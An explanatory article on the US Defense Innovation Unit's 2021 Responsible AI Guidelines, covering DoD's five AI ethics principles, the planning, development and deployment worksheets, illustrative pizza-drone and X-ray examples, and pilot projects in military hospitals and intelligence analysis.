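# The Defense Innovation Unit's Responsible AI Guidelines (2021)

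## Why the Defense Innovation Unit wrote the guidelines

The Responsible AI Guidelines are a set of flowcharts and worksheets for people who build artificial intelligence (AI) for the US military. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) published them in November 2021. DIU is an office of the US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since 2025. It works to bring commercial technology into the armed forces, mostly by paying companies to build and test prototypes. "Responsible AI" is DoD's term for designing, developing, deploying and using AI in line with five ethical principles that the department adopted in February 2020. Each principle is one sentence long and comes without instructions. DIU turned the principles into questions that a project team answers in writing as it plans, develops and deploys a system.

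### The five principles and the study behind them

In 2018 news broke that Google was helping DoD with Project Maven, which uses algorithms to interpret aerial images of war zones. Thousands of Google employees protested, according to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021). Google dropped out in 2018 because of the protests, Courthouse News reported, and Microsoft and Amazon were among the companies that took its place.

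In July 2018 DoD asked the Defense Innovation Board to propose ethical principles for AI. The Board, then chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, is a committee of outside advisers that is separate from DIU and does not speak for DoD. Its stated reasons for the work went well beyond Google. In the supporting document to its *AI Principles* (2019), the Board argued that DoD's old ties to universities and companies had weakened over thirty years. It also warned that norms for military AI were largely undeveloped and could come to reflect authoritarian values as easily as democratic ones.

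The Defense Innovation Board's study took 15 months. Experts met behind closed doors at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford between January and April 2019. The public could speak at sessions held alongside the Carnegie Mellon and Stanford meetings, but a government shutdown forced the Board to cancel the one at Harvard. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilian officials scrutinized a draft. By its own count, the Board consulted over 100 experts and received almost 200 pages of public comments. It also ran a classified session in which participants tried to find fault with the principles. Heather Roff, a researcher the Board brought in for the project, did most of the writing. The Board presented the result at Georgetown University on October 31, 2019. CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown* covers the event.

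DoD adopted the five principles about four months later, for combat and non-combat uses alike. The official wording is in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. In plain terms:

- Responsible: DoD personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and they remain responsible for the AI that the department develops, deploys and uses.
- Equitable: DoD takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in its AI.
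- Traceable: The relevant personnel understand a system and how its makers developed it, and they can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
- Reliable: Each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and DoD tests its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: Engineers build each system to do its intended job and to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and DoD can shut it off if it behaves in ways nobody intended.

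DoD somewhat weakened the Board's text when adopting it. The Board had wanted human beings to remain responsible for the development, use, and "outcomes" of AI systems, but DoD left out "outcomes." DoD also promised to "minimize" unintended bias, where the Board had written "avoid."

The announcement made the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which coordinated AI work across DoD at the time, the focal point for putting the principles into effect. The Board had also made twelve recommendations for DoD's own offices to carry out, including better testing methods, training programs and a way of sorting AI uses by risk. A company already under contract could read all of these documents without learning what to change in its work.

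### How DIU buys technology, and why vendors asked

DIU dates from 2015 (C4ISRNET, *Defense Innovation Unit publishes ethical AI guidelines*, 2021). Jared Dunnmon, then its technical director for AI and machine learning, explained its method at a January 2022 panel, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Responsible AI from Principles to Practice* (2022). DIU starts with a problem that some part of DoD needs solved and checks that a commercial market could solve it. It then posts a description of the problem, about two pages long. Companies send in proposals, and those with the better ones come in to pitch. DIU then picks a winner and negotiates an agreement, which it aims to sign within 90 days of posting the problem.

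The company then spends one to two years building and testing its prototype. If the prototype meets the military customer's success criteria, DIU writes a memo confirming that it worked, and DoD may then buy the product at scale. The legal basis for this process is "other transaction" authority, which lets DoD make agreements outside most ordinary procurement rules. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *DIU Issues Step-by-Step Guidelines for Defense Stakeholders to Responsibly Use AI* (2021) that a successful prototype can lead to a production contract with no new competition. This makes it more important to raise ethical questions during the prototype phase, because there may be no later round of bidding in which to raise them.

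The method also determines which vendors DIU works with. DIU looks for products that fall between pure research and off-the-shelf goods. Dunnmon's examples were a young start-up's technology, a product from another industry that needs adapting, and an internal tool that a large company has never sold. Crowell & Moring reported that most of the AI companies DIU works with are new to federal business. Such firms have little practice in working out which parts of a defense policy apply to them.

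Dunnmon told the Brookings audience that as soon as the principles came out, DIU's commercial partners asked, "this is great, but what does this mean I actually have to do?" In a statement for *The DIU's Responsible AI Guidelines*, published by the business site Emerj, Dunnmon and Carol Smith of Carnegie Mellon University conceded that the principles "do not prescribe a methodology or offer concrete directions." The traceable principle, for instance, calls for "relevant personnel" to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology. A start-up cannot tell from those words whether the personnel are its own engineers, the program manager (the government official who runs the project) or the soldier who will use the system, or how much any of them must understand.

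Dunnmon wanted a process that any DIU program could repeat, rather than a separate answer for each vendor. He thought an answer tailored to one program would not apply to the many others DIU runs. He told Federal News Network that the guidelines were also meant to hold DIU itself accountable for how it ran its programs.

Roff, who sat on the same Brookings panel, welcomed the result. She thought DIU had made the principles she had drafted more concrete, and much of what it asked for was what the Board had expected. But she worried about the buying method. She argued that an office that exists to move prototypes quickly has an incentive to match a product to a problem and deploy it before anyone has thought about training, the older systems it must connect to, or how a commander will come to understand its risks. Many sensible purchases could add up to what she called a "tyranny of small decisions."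 A worksheet attached to one project can slow that project down enough for people to think, but it is a weaker remedy for a problem that appears only when DoD looks at all its purchases together.

### Drafting and release

DIU began the work in March 2020, one month after DoD adopted the principles, without waiting for central direction. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered the JAIC to coordinate responsible AI policy across the department more than a year later, in May 2021, according to *Putting Principles into Practice* (2022), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. In a 2021 report quoted by Perez, a reporter at the trade publication MeriTalk, DIU explained that as ethical questions about AI drew more attention, it "became incumbent upon DIU" to show how its projects could put the principles into practice.

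DIU's partner was the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, a research center that does much of its work for DoD. The institute's chief executive, Paul Nielsen, had already taken part in the Board's consultations on the principles. Dunnmon and Bryce Goodman were among the authors at DIU. The Software Engineering Institute (2022) named two contributors from its AI division, Smith, who studies how people and machines interact, and the design researcher Alexandrea Van Deusen. Their backgrounds suited the guidelines, which are made up of forms that both engineers and officials have to fill in.

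The team spent 18 months drafting the guidelines, according to Vergun's article for DoD's news service, *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*. It took comments from companies, academics, the JAIC and other government officials, and tested the questions on live projects as it worked. DIU released the guidelines on November 15, 2021. It described them as unfinished and asked for suggestions. Dunnmon called them a "best working hypothesis."

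### Whether the guidelines bind anyone

Press coverage gave the impression that DoD had made a rule. In *The Department of Defense is issuing AI ethics guidelines for tech contractors*, published in MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2021) reported that DIU would "require third-party developers to use" the guidelines when building military AI, from personnel software to target recognition. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, repeated the word "required" in its summary, *Department of Defense issues responsible AI guidelines*. A DIU spokesperson encouraged this reading by telling VentureBeat that the guidelines were "highly prescriptive."

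Dunnmon, however, told Federal News Network that DIU was offering its advice "not as DoD policy, but as guidelines," and Vergun's article described the guidelines as applying only to DIU's own programs.

DIU addressed the confusion a year later, after some vendors had consulted their lawyers about their obligations. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* classed the guidelines as program recommendations rather than legal requirements. No particular statute defines compliance with them. A company may still have a contractual duty to follow them, and it usually shows that it has done so with a completed worksheet that DIU has accepted.

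Heaven was therefore right about some companies but not all of them. A firm that sells AI to the Army through another office doesn't have to follow DIU's guidelines, but a firm whose DIU agreement includes them must complete the worksheets, and DIU decides whether the answers are good enough. DIU wrote that a successful process means the team has raised and documented the issues, not necessarily resolved all of them. It wanted vendors to admit weaknesses without fear of legal or contractual consequences, which is a reasonable way to get honest answers. It also means that an accepted worksheet does not certify that a system is safe or fair.

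### Two objections to the principles

Some of the criticism of the guidelines in 2021 was about the principles they were based on. Meredith Whittaker had helped lead the Google protests over Maven and later worked at the AI Now Institute, a research center that studies the social effects of AI. The institute objected to any suggestion that she had helped shape the Board's study, and told MIT Technology Review that she was "never meaningfully consulted" in it.

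The Board's published list of participants cannot settle the matter, because Whittaker's name is not on it but several experts asked the Board to withhold theirs. The Board did hear from skeptics of military AI, since the list includes Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association. The list does not show whether the Board changed anything because of them, and the Board cautioned that participants did not necessarily endorse the outcome. The complaint concerns a study that ended two years before DIU published, and it gives no reason to think the worksheets contain the wrong questions.

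Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, pointed out that the equitable principle commits DoD to minimizing "unintended bias" but doesn't address intended bias. Military software needs some intended bias. For example, a system that finds enemy vehicles should treat a tank and an ambulance differently. But the adopted principle doesn't limit which intended biases are permissible or specify who decides. A critic writing in The Intercept (2019) had already attacked the Board's principles for embracing "permissibly biased" algorithms. The Board's draft had at least mentioned harm to persons, though only inadvertent harm, and DoD cut that clause.

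DIU had no power to rewrite the principle, but its worksheets can partly fill the gap. Teams use them to identify who a system might harm and how badly, and that harm can come from deliberate design choices as well as accidents.

Goodman told MIT Technology Review, in remarks that VentureBeat summarized, that the guidelines were not meant as a cure-all. They offer no universally reliable way to fix biased data or a badly chosen algorithm, and they might not apply to a proposed national security system that cannot be deployed responsibly. They also do not mention autonomous weapons, which many of DoD's critics care about most. DoD already had a separate policy for those weapons, Directive 3000.09 of 2012. Neither document was likely to persuade people who reject the whole idea of military AI ethics.

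## What the worksheets ask at each stage

DIU split an AI system's life into planning, development and deployment, and made a flowchart and a worksheet for each. In planning, as Perez summarized it, officials and contractors design a system to solve a given problem. In development they write its code, evaluate it and revise it. In deployment they use the system on the real problem. The flowchart puts the questions in order, and the team writes its answers on the worksheet. Emerj called the result a kind of map made of questions and if-then scenarios that test a project's assumptions.

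A team should satisfy the questions for one stage before moving to the next, according to *Ethics for an Automated Army*, a news summary from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI. Some subjects come up more than once. For instance, a team considers possible harm before it builds anything and again when people are using the system.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) wrote in its 2022 review that vendors, the military customer and DIU's program managers must all address the worksheet questions. The vendor's engineers complete much of the paperwork because they know the data and the model. The customer knows how its people do the job now and what goes wrong when they do it badly. The program manager coordinates the work. Dunnmon told Federal News Network that writing the answers down also prevents misunderstandings, since a vendor can easily interpret a request slightly differently from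 the official who made it.

### Planning

Dunnmon listed the first planning questions: what is the task, what is the input, what is the output, and what is the benchmark for measuring performance? "Help with disaster relief" would be too vague an answer. A usable one might be that the system takes satellite photographs from before and after a flood and produces a map of damaged buildings, because an engineer can build that and an official can check whether it works.

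The team then chooses metrics to measure how well the system does the task, and states a baseline, which is how well people do the task today. Dunnmon wanted teams to be able to state the task, the measure and the current method "crisply and concisely." He thought a team that couldn't do so would never be able to tell whether the rest of the project was worth the effort.

Carol Smith, who helped write the guidelines, suggested in her teaching slides, *Implementing Responsible, Human-Centered AI* (2022), that teams begin by asking whether a problem suits AI at all and how they will know that they have improved anything. The slides are general advice and not part of DIU's forms, but they show the reason for a baseline, which is that the present method might turn out to be good enough.

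Next, the team must know where its data came from and explain how it determined that the data is relevant. For example, a company may have perfect records for photographs it took in a desert, but those photographs may still be useless for a system that will work in a forest. Smith illustrated the same danger by comparing the images a model trains on with those it later encounters. If the training images are incomplete, the model is unlikely to recognize what they left out.

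The Software Engineering Institute's *Responsible AI* (2022), a set of training slides on the traceable principle, gives a fuller idea of a good answer about data. It recommends recording why and how the data's creator collected it and what it contains. It points to two standard documents for this purpose, datasheets for datasets and model cards for trained models. Margaret Mitchell, who criticized the equitable principle, was the lead author of the paper that proposed model cards.

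A vendor can answer the worksheets well without handing over its source code. When one company hesitated to explain how it checked for unintended bias, DIU told it that the code was neither necessary nor sufficient. DIU wanted a description of the metrics the company used in training and deployment. Reading a program's code may not show how often the trained model makes mistakes about a particular group of people.

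The last part of planning deals with the people who might use the technology and those it might harm. Crowell & Moring reported that the worksheets include procedures for identifying both groups, the possible harms and how to avoid them. The two groups often differ. When a doctor uses a diagnostic system, for example, its errors may harm the patient.

DIU calls this exercise harms modeling. The team lists who could be hurt, how, how badly and how likely, then what would reduce the harm. Smith's slides give some idea of what a thorough list covers. She told teams to consider malicious uses as well as good ones, speculate about severe abuse, and take the perspective of groups that designers often overlook. She also wanted a plan for when something goes wrong: who can report the problem and to whom, whether someone can turn the system off, and who gets notified.

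Harms modeling takes more writing than most of the other questions. DIU warned that both it and plans to deal with errors might need "extensive elaboration." The risk assessment in the planning sheet is meant to give everyone on the team a common understanding of the risks. DIU did not design it to sort projects into dangerous and harmless ones, or to decide how much scrutiny each should get.

### A planning sheet for pizza delivery drones

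DIU teaches the planning stage with an exercise about pizza-delivery drones. Its workshop materials describe the drones and include a planning worksheet for them. The answers and numbers below are invented to show how such a worksheet works and do not come from DIU's exercise. Suppose a kitchen on a military base fills 1,000 orders a week and wants to replace its drivers with drones.

| Planning question | Invented answer |
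|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether the drop-off spot at an address is clear, then lower a pizza onto it |
| Input | Camera images of the spot from above |
| Output | "Clear" or "not clear"; after "not clear," the drone flies back to the kitchen |
| Metrics | Share of orders that arrive within 30 minutes; wrong "clear" decisions per 10,000 orders |
| Baseline | Drivers bring 90% of orders within 30 minutes, at $6.50 an order |
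| Data | 40,000 images that the vendor took over one suburb in summer |
| Users | Kitchen staff, a remote operator and customers |
| Other people affected | Passers-by, children near the drop-off spot, neighbors under the route and the present drivers |

The data row already shows a problem with the vendor's images. The vendor knows exactly where they came from, but none shows snow or an apartment block, and the base has both. The team should collect more images or limit where and when the drones fly.

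For harms modeling, the team might start with a drone that lowers a pizza onto a person, which could cause a serious injury. If the system makes two wrong "clear" decisions per 10,000 orders, the kitchen's 52,000 orders a year would lead to about ten such errors. A remote operator who looks at each image before the drop might catch eight of them, leaving about two a year.

A less obvious harm falls on people in apartment blocks. The drone finds no clear spot, turns back, and their dinner never comes. Nobody gets hurt, but it happens to the same customers every night. A team that thought only about accidents would probably miss this. The kitchen could keep one driver for those addresses.

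Suppose the drones in a trial deliver 94% of orders on time, at $5.50 an order before the cost of monitoring. With the baseline in the table, the kitchen can see that the drones would get 40 more pizzas a week to customers on time. Without the baseline, it couldn't tell whether the drones were an improvement. If the drivers had been delivering 97% on time, the drones would make 30 more orders late every week, but the trial's report would contain the same figures.

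The baseline matters for money too. The drones save $1 an order, or $52,000 a year. If monitoring them costs $60,000 a year, the kitchen pays $8,000 a year more than it does now and gets about 2,080 extra on-time deliveries, at just under $4 each. Someone can then decide whether that is a good bargain or whether to hire another driver instead.

A complete baseline would also include the harm the present method causes. The drivers may have a road accident every year. Two badly placed pizzas could do more or less harm than that, depending on the injuries, but the team can't compare them if it has recorded only the drivers' speed.

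### Development

In the development stage, the vendor has to show how it will keep control of the system. *Ethics for an Automated Army* lists the main subjects: how the vendor will prevent manipulation of data, who is responsible for changes in the system's capabilities, and what the procedures are for monitoring and auditing. VentureBeat added that developers must address the effects of flawed data.

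Tradewind AI's *Responsibility Flows Questionnaire*, part of DoD's later RAI Toolkit, has a fuller version of the manipulation question. It covers both intentional and unintentional manipulation of a model's data and outputs, and requires the name of whoever is responsible for carrying out the plan. An enemy might slip false labels into the training data, but a technician who shrinks all the images to save storage space may do as much damage by accident. A vendor that described only its passwords and firewalls would not have addressed accidental manipulation.

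Someone might find a doormat pattern that the drones' model always mistakes for clear ground. The kitchen might also replace its cameras with cheaper ones whose images look different. The team can test for both before the first delivery.

The question about changes is partly about who has the authority to approve them. Suppose the vendor's engineer lowers the confidence required for the model to label a spot "clear." This one-line software change would allow more deliveries, but more pizzas would land on people nearby. An adequate answer would name the person who may approve such a change and the tests that must come first. "The engineering team" would be a poor answer because it doesn't identify a particular person to question or hold responsible.

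Monitoring continually checks how a system performs, while an audit separately examines how its makers built it and whether their records support their claims. The team has to plan for both while it is still developing the system. If the software doesn't record the images behind its decisions, an auditor investigating an accident won't be able to examine them. In its slides, the Software Engineering Institute encourages officials to challenge any claim that a system is "unknowable" or "opaque," and to keep asking which metrics it uses and who is ultimately responsible.

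Dunnmon thought the whole process mattered, including what happens after release. When an interviewer suggested that the data might matter more to ethics than the algorithm does, he disagreed, because a team can take sensible data and still train a model that goes against its principles.

### Deployment

Once the system is in use, the team has to keep checking that its earlier answers are still true. *Ethics for an Automated Army* describes continuous assessments of whether the data remains valid and the system operates as planned, along with a record of any harm it causes. VentureBeat quoted the guidelines as telling developers to "confirm that new data doesn't degrade system performance."

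The task can change. If the base starts sending medicine by drone, an on-time rate of 94% may no longer be good enough, even though the drones fly as well as before. Conditions can also change while the task stays the same. When the first snow falls, the camera records white ground that appears nowhere in the summer images. Dunnmon described this as a change in the environment that makes the assumptions behind a model incorrect.

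If the vendor fixes the model by retraining it on winter images, it may then do worse in summer. A sensible team therefore keeps some of the old images and tests each new version on both old and new ones. Smith advised teams to watch for this kind of shift in data, as well as for bias and brittleness (a tendency to fail when conditions change slightly).

The team also repeats its harms modeling, now using real events. For example, the remote operator may have stopped looking closely at the images after months of correct decisions. Smith called this over-trust, meaning trust in a system beyond what it can do. If the operator now catches only four out of ten wrong decisions, bad drops rise from about two a year to about six, even though the software hasn't changed.

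Dunnmon said a team had to do all this "every single day," and he admitted that it costs money. He thought the expense could be worthwhile for a system that searches a billion documents, because no human could read them all. Some people who saw what it takes to maintain an AI system told DIU they weren't sure it was worth it, and Dunnmon said they might be right.

### Which principles the questions serve

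There is no separate worksheet for each of DoD's five principles. The table below matches the main questions to the principles by comparing each question's subject with the principles' official wording. Smith (2022) reproduces that wording in full in *DoD Responsible AI (RAI) Strategy and Implementation Pathway*. Some questions could reasonably go in more than one row.

| Principle | Questions that serve it most directly |
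|---|---|
| Responsible | Who may change the system; who could be harmed and what would reduce the harm |
| Equitable | Whether the data is relevant to the people and places involved; which groups would bear the harms |
| Traceable | Where the data came from; which metrics the team uses; how someone can audit the system |
| Reliable | What the task is; how performance compares with the baseline; how the team prevents manipulation; whether the task and data are still valid |
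| Governable | How the team monitors the system; how it handles errors; whether new harms have appeared |

The worksheets give the most attention to the principle that AI should be reliable. This makes sense because a buyer of prototypes needs to know whether they work, and ethical questions about reliability are usually also good engineering questions.

Equitable seems to be the principle the worksheets cover least. DIU did expect vendors, including the company that worried about its trade secrets, to explain how they check for unintended bias. But bias comes up mostly under the broader subjects of data and harm. A team could give the full history of its data and a long list of possible harms without comparing the system's error rates for different groups. In the drone example, the apartment residents are not visible in the 94% average and appear only if someone thinks to list them.

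Smith's aim was broader than the principle's. She told her audience that every system has some bias, because people collect data and build systems for a reason, and that some of this bias is helpful. She wanted to reduce bias that is "unintended, unwanted, and/or harmful," which would include harmful bias that somebody intended, the case Mitchell thought the principle had missed. But the principle's wording stayed the same, so a vendor could still answer only the narrower question about unintended bias.

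VentureBeat also noted that bias can enter not only through datasets but also when researchers decide how to turn a problem into a task for AI, select and prepare the data, or design the model. The planning sheet at least makes the team write down its task, so that others can question it. The drone team defined its task around clear drop-off spots, which excluded the apartment blocks before anyone had trained a model. But the people who chose the task also fill in the sheet, and they may not see anything wrong with their choice.

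### No pass mark

A team can use the worksheet to find out that a pizza service might make two wrong drops a year, but it still has to judge whether that number is acceptable. DIU's 2022 review refers to completing the sheets to an "acceptable standard," but it gives no score that a project must reach and no level of harm that would stop one.

In practice the standard depends on the program manager and the experts who help review the answers. DIU found some early answers too short to show whether a program complied. It recommended that program managers tell vendors at the start how much effort they expect and, ideally, show them examples. This would help with short answers, but not much with a long, careful answer that describes an unacceptable risk.

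There is a good argument for leaving out a fixed limit, because any limit loose enough for every project would be useless for the dangerous ones. DIU has used the guidelines on projects as different as supply chain analysis and underwater autonomy. A wrong forecast about spare parts may cause a week's delay, while an underwater vehicle that takes a wrong turn could hit a diver.

But a project could set its own limit, ideally during planning, before anyone has spent a year on the prototype. Smith's slides include the question "What lines won't our AI cross?" The drone team might write that it will ground the fleet after one injury. Without such a limit, a team that has already built its system will be tempted to accept whatever harm it finds.

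### Autonomous weapons

The most prominent objection to the guidelines in 2021 was that they did not address autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. DeepLearning.AI's editors wrote that such weapons "lurk in the background" of any discussion of military AI and supported a United Nations proposal to ban fully autonomous ones. VentureBeat noted that some ethicists, and regulators in countries including Belgium and Germany, also opposed autonomous weapons.

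Goodman replied in MIT Technology Review that people higher up in the government make the rules for these weapons. He was right about DIU's powers, since an office that buys prototypes cannot ban a class of weapon for the whole department. Dunnmon added that a valid result of using the guidelines is "to decide not to pursue a particular system." A team could therefore work through the planning questions for a weapon and conclude that nobody should build it.

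Dropping a project is a real option, but it depends heavily on who is deciding. The vendor wants the contract, the military customer asked for the system, and DIU exists to get new technology into use. The doubts Dunnmon described to Federal News Network were about whether a system was worth the cost of maintaining it. It is easier to drop a project because it costs too much than because it is wrong, especially when everyone involved would like it to go ahead.

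Harms modeling is also harder to apply to a weapon. Any injury from a pizza drone counts against the system, but a weapon is supposed to injure people, so the team must first separate the harm it intends from the harm it wants to prevent. It would have to consider civilians, soldiers trying to surrender and friendly troops, and know the conditions under which a commander might use the weapon. A general question about who could be hurt allows for these considerations but doesn't require any of them. A separate set of questions for each kind of military use would serve a weapons team better, but would mean giving up the single repeatable process that Dunnmon wanted.

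## What happened when projects used the guidelines

DIU tried the worksheets on live projects while still writing them. Its 2021 report described two of these projects, one in military hospitals and one in intelligence analysis. In 2022 DIU ran a larger trial with 11 vendors and published what it had learned, including several things that had gone badly.

### Cancer slides and X-rays

The hospital project, Predictive Health, began in 2020 and was meant to help military doctors diagnose illness faster and more accurately. Its suppliers were Google, Jenoptik and Enlitic, according to *New Guidelines Help Operationalize The Defense Department's "Ethical Principles for AI"*, an article by Quantifind, the vendor in the intelligence project.

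Google, which had left Project Maven two years earlier, worked with the optics company Jenoptik on a microscope whose software marks suspected cancer in the field of view as a doctor looks at a tissue sample. AI Business' *Augmented Reality Microscope Enables More Accurate Tumor Diagnoses* reported that Google developed the software and Jenoptik handled the hardware. *Sharper Vision for Cancer*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, describes four algorithms. Three look for cancers of the breast, cervix and prostate, and the fourth looks for unusually rapid cell division. Google Cloud (2020) announced that the early version was for research use only.

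Enlitic supplied software for radiologists, who read X-rays and other scans. It announced a two-year pilot at several military and veterans' hospitals, with clinical studies to follow. In a talk covered by GovCIO Media's *AI Partnerships Are Improving Defense Health, Business, Disaster Aid*, Dunnmon said such software could sort scans by urgency, for example by spotting bleeding on a head scan. He reported that radiologists using AI in the vendor's trials read cases 21% faster. They were also 11% more sensitive, meaning they missed fewer real problems, and 9% more specific, meaning they raised fewer false alarms.

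Averages can hide a serious failure. According to *Ethics for an Automated Army*, the guidelines helped a team realize that its X-ray system could deny critical care to patients with certain rare conditions. The team then tested the model on rare classes of X-ray images. The system was probably Enlitic's, since Google and Jenoptik were working on tissue samples.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 of a hospital's X-ray patients need urgent care, and 20 of them have a rare condition. The software flags 931 of the 980 patients with common conditions, which is 95%, but only 5 of the 20 with the rare one. Its overall score is 93.6%, close to the 95% it would get if it worked equally well for everyone. But if doctors read the flagged scans first, the 15 patients with the rare condition whom it missed will have to wait. The team has to score the rare condition separately to see the problem, and it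 may need to collect more images first, because with only 20 cases a single mistake changes the score by five percentage points.

Researchers call this problem hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found that a chest X-ray model did far worse on patients without a chest drain than its overall results suggested. A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, so the model did best on the patients who needed it least, because a doctor had already found and treated their condition.

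Dunnmon, DIU's technical director for AI, co-wrote that paper, so he knew about this kind of failure two years before the guidelines came out. That makes it hard to tell how much credit the worksheet deserves. Its question about who could be harmed is a good prompt for someone who already knows that an average can hide how a model performs on rare diseases. A hospital using the same form without such an expert might have written only "misdiagnosed patients."

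Testing on rare classes can also find weaknesses only in the classes that someone thinks to test. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter to doctors don't always match the patient information that developers have. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that models can fail because of characteristics of the image itself that are not in any hospital record. After a test found a weakness, the team would still have to retrain the model or avoid using it on the affected patients. DeepLearning.AI's summary does not give the test results or mention any such step.

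The microscope got further than many prototypes do. The Defense Innovation Unit's *AI-Enabled Microscopes Demonstrate the Potential for More Timely and Accurate Cancer Detection* (2023) reported that ten military and veterans' hospitals were trying the tools in one study and that a second included 13 microscopes. A DoD team had also published an assessment of the model for detecting breast cancer in lymph nodes. DIU planned for Jenoptik to sell the microscope to government buyers as a research instrument. But Engadget's *Google is developing an AI-powered microscope to help doctors spot cancer* reported that doctors had not yet used it to diagnose patients. DIU's 2023 account lists Google and Jenoptik as partners but not Enlitic, so it is unclear what became of the radiology software.

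### Linking people and companies

The intelligence project was called "Countering Foreign Malign Influence." Foreign governments use networks of officials and business people to gain influence abroad, and much of this activity leaves traces in data that anyone can read or buy. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU successfully transitions prototypes to counter foreign malign influence* (2022) lists news, blogs, social media and patent databases among the sources. No team of analysts could read all of this data. DIU hired two companies to work on the problem, Accrete in March 2020 and Quantifind that September.

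Quantifind's system builds a knowledge graph, a map of people and organizations and the connections between them. Dunnmon explained the steps at the Brookings Institution panel. Some models find names in the documents. The system must then determine whether the John Smith in one document is the same person as the John Smith in another. Other models look for particular relationships, such as Bob having invested in Jane's company. There may be hundreds of these models, and an analyst sees only the finished map.

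The worksheet's question about metrics therefore had more than one answer. One measure is how well analysts do their job with the system. Dunnmon suggested taking a set of known cases and measuring how many of them analysts find, and how quickly. Each model within the system also has its own error rate, and he said it was "a tricky question" how one model's failure affects the final result.

Suppose a link on the map depends on three steps: finding the names, matching them to the right people and identifying the relationship. If the model for each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, only about 86% of the links will be right.

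Improving one model can make the map worse. Suppose Quantifind installs a better name-finder that is right 98% of the time. It picks up more obscure names, which are harder to match to the right people, so the accuracy of the matching step falls from 95% to 90%, and only about 84% of the links are right. A team that tested only the name-finder would miss the drop, and one that tested only the finished map wouldn't know which model to fix. For this reason, according to Quantifind's summary, DIU's report stressed continually measuring both the individual models and the whole system.

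The report also found that the team had to weigh the gains from larger language models against the biases and irregular performance they can introduce. A larger model might correctly identify "the minister's brother-in-law" in one sentence as the investor named in the next. But it may also have absorbed more of the associations in its training text. If news stories often mention people from a certain country alongside money laundering, the model could flag an ordinary investment by someone from that country as suspicious. It might also do better on average but worse on names translated from another alphabet. A sensible team would compare the old and new models across languages and nationalities before deciding whether the gain is worth having.

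Dunnmon said that someone should be assigned to check the system's output for errors and that the team should be able to go back to an earlier version of a model. He also said the system shows analysts the document behind each link so they can decide whether to believe the link.

The worksheet includes a question about the people affected as well as the users. Dunnmon answered that anyone an investigation could affect is a stakeholder in the algorithm. This matters because the people on the map didn't ask to be there, and most will never know they are. Social media adds people to this group whose only connection to a suspect may be an online conversation.

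But Dunnmon did not describe any way for these people to correct a mistake, and neither did Quantifind in its articles. An analyst who checks the source documents may also miss a case of mistaken identity. For example, an article may correctly report that John Smith invested in a suspicious company, but the system may have attached it to a different John Smith. To notice the error, the analyst would need other details, such as an age or an address, and a reason to look for them.

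Quantifind told DIU that the guidelines' questions helped both sides raise known problems early and "get them on the table." In Quantifind's press release, *The Report Provides a Process for Operationalizing the DoD's Ethical Principles* (2021), co-founder John Stockton said the guidelines showed promise for speeding up the adoption of technology. DoD's news service repeated the quotation in Vergun's article. Quantifind's praise is weak evidence because the company was hoping to sell its product to DoD at the time, and it won a production contract in September 2022.

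Quantifind also wrote, as a compliment, that the guidelines mirrored many principles it already followed. This suggests that the worksheets may have changed little about how the company worked. They may have been more useful to the officials working with the company, who could now see what it was doing.

When DIU announced the production contracts for Quantifind and Accrete, it wrote that its guidelines "ensure" that the technology is tested for compliance with DoD's principles. That claim is stronger than DIU's own standard of success, which requires only that a team document its problems.

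### The 2022 trial

The 11 vendors in the trial were all building prototypes for the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU). DIU's review grouped the lessons under legal, procurement, technical and operational headings and made recommendations under each, many of them for DoD as a whole.

DIU estimated that each of the three worksheets takes 2 to 6 hours, or 6 to 18 hours in total. This is very little time for a one- or two-year project, although DIU warned that it varies considerably with the project's risks. DIU wanted the work written into the contract's statement of work so that vendors could plan and charge for it. Otherwise, vendors have a reason to rush the forms. Some seem to have done so, which would explain why DIU learned so little from their first answers.

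The company that hesitated to explain its bias checks feared revealing commercially sensitive information about its algorithm. DIU accepted a description of its metrics and promised to keep the answers confidential, sharing them only with the company's permission or if the law required disclosure. This satisfied the company, but it also prevents outsiders from reading the worksheets and judging the answers.

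The hours also exclude expert help, which was much of the effort. Each project had a program manager and a technical expert from DIU, with support from a separate team that included ethics specialists. DIU had tried to keep the process light but still called the demand on staff "considerable," and it said that its experts had been integral to the results. The best arrangement was usually to put a technical expert in charge of the responsible AI work, who could then call on others. An office without such experts could download the same worksheets but would have trouble judging whether the answers were good.

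DIU also had no systematic way to decide which projects needed the most attention, since the risk assessment in the planning worksheet does not serve that purpose. DIU recommended a short screening test that DoD could use before the review begins, so that experts could concentrate on the riskiest projects.

### Monitoring and audits

The trial's most worrying results concerned systems already in use. DIU found that DoD often lacked the people or tools to monitor a vendor's system, so it relied on vendors to monitor their own. DIU's military customers rarely budgeted for monitoring. Most vendors that reached the deployment stage were slow or reluctant to explain how they maintained their models unless DIU specifically required it. Vendors also often gave low priority to tools for observing or explaining a model's behavior, because the tools were complicated to add or the vendor lacked the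 staff.

This undermines the part of the guidelines that Dunnmon considered most important. He had told the Brookings audience that AI differs from ordinary software because it needs constant checking after deployment. A vendor can write a good monitoring plan quickly, but someone has to pay for the monitoring every month for years.

Dunnmon was willing to drop a project if proper monitoring cost too much, but Roff warned on the same panel against treating cost as the only test. She cited the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car in which people burned to death after crashes. In her account, Ford found that paying the victims would cost less than recalling the cars. A military customer could make a similar mistake by keeping a useful system and cutting the budget for checking it.

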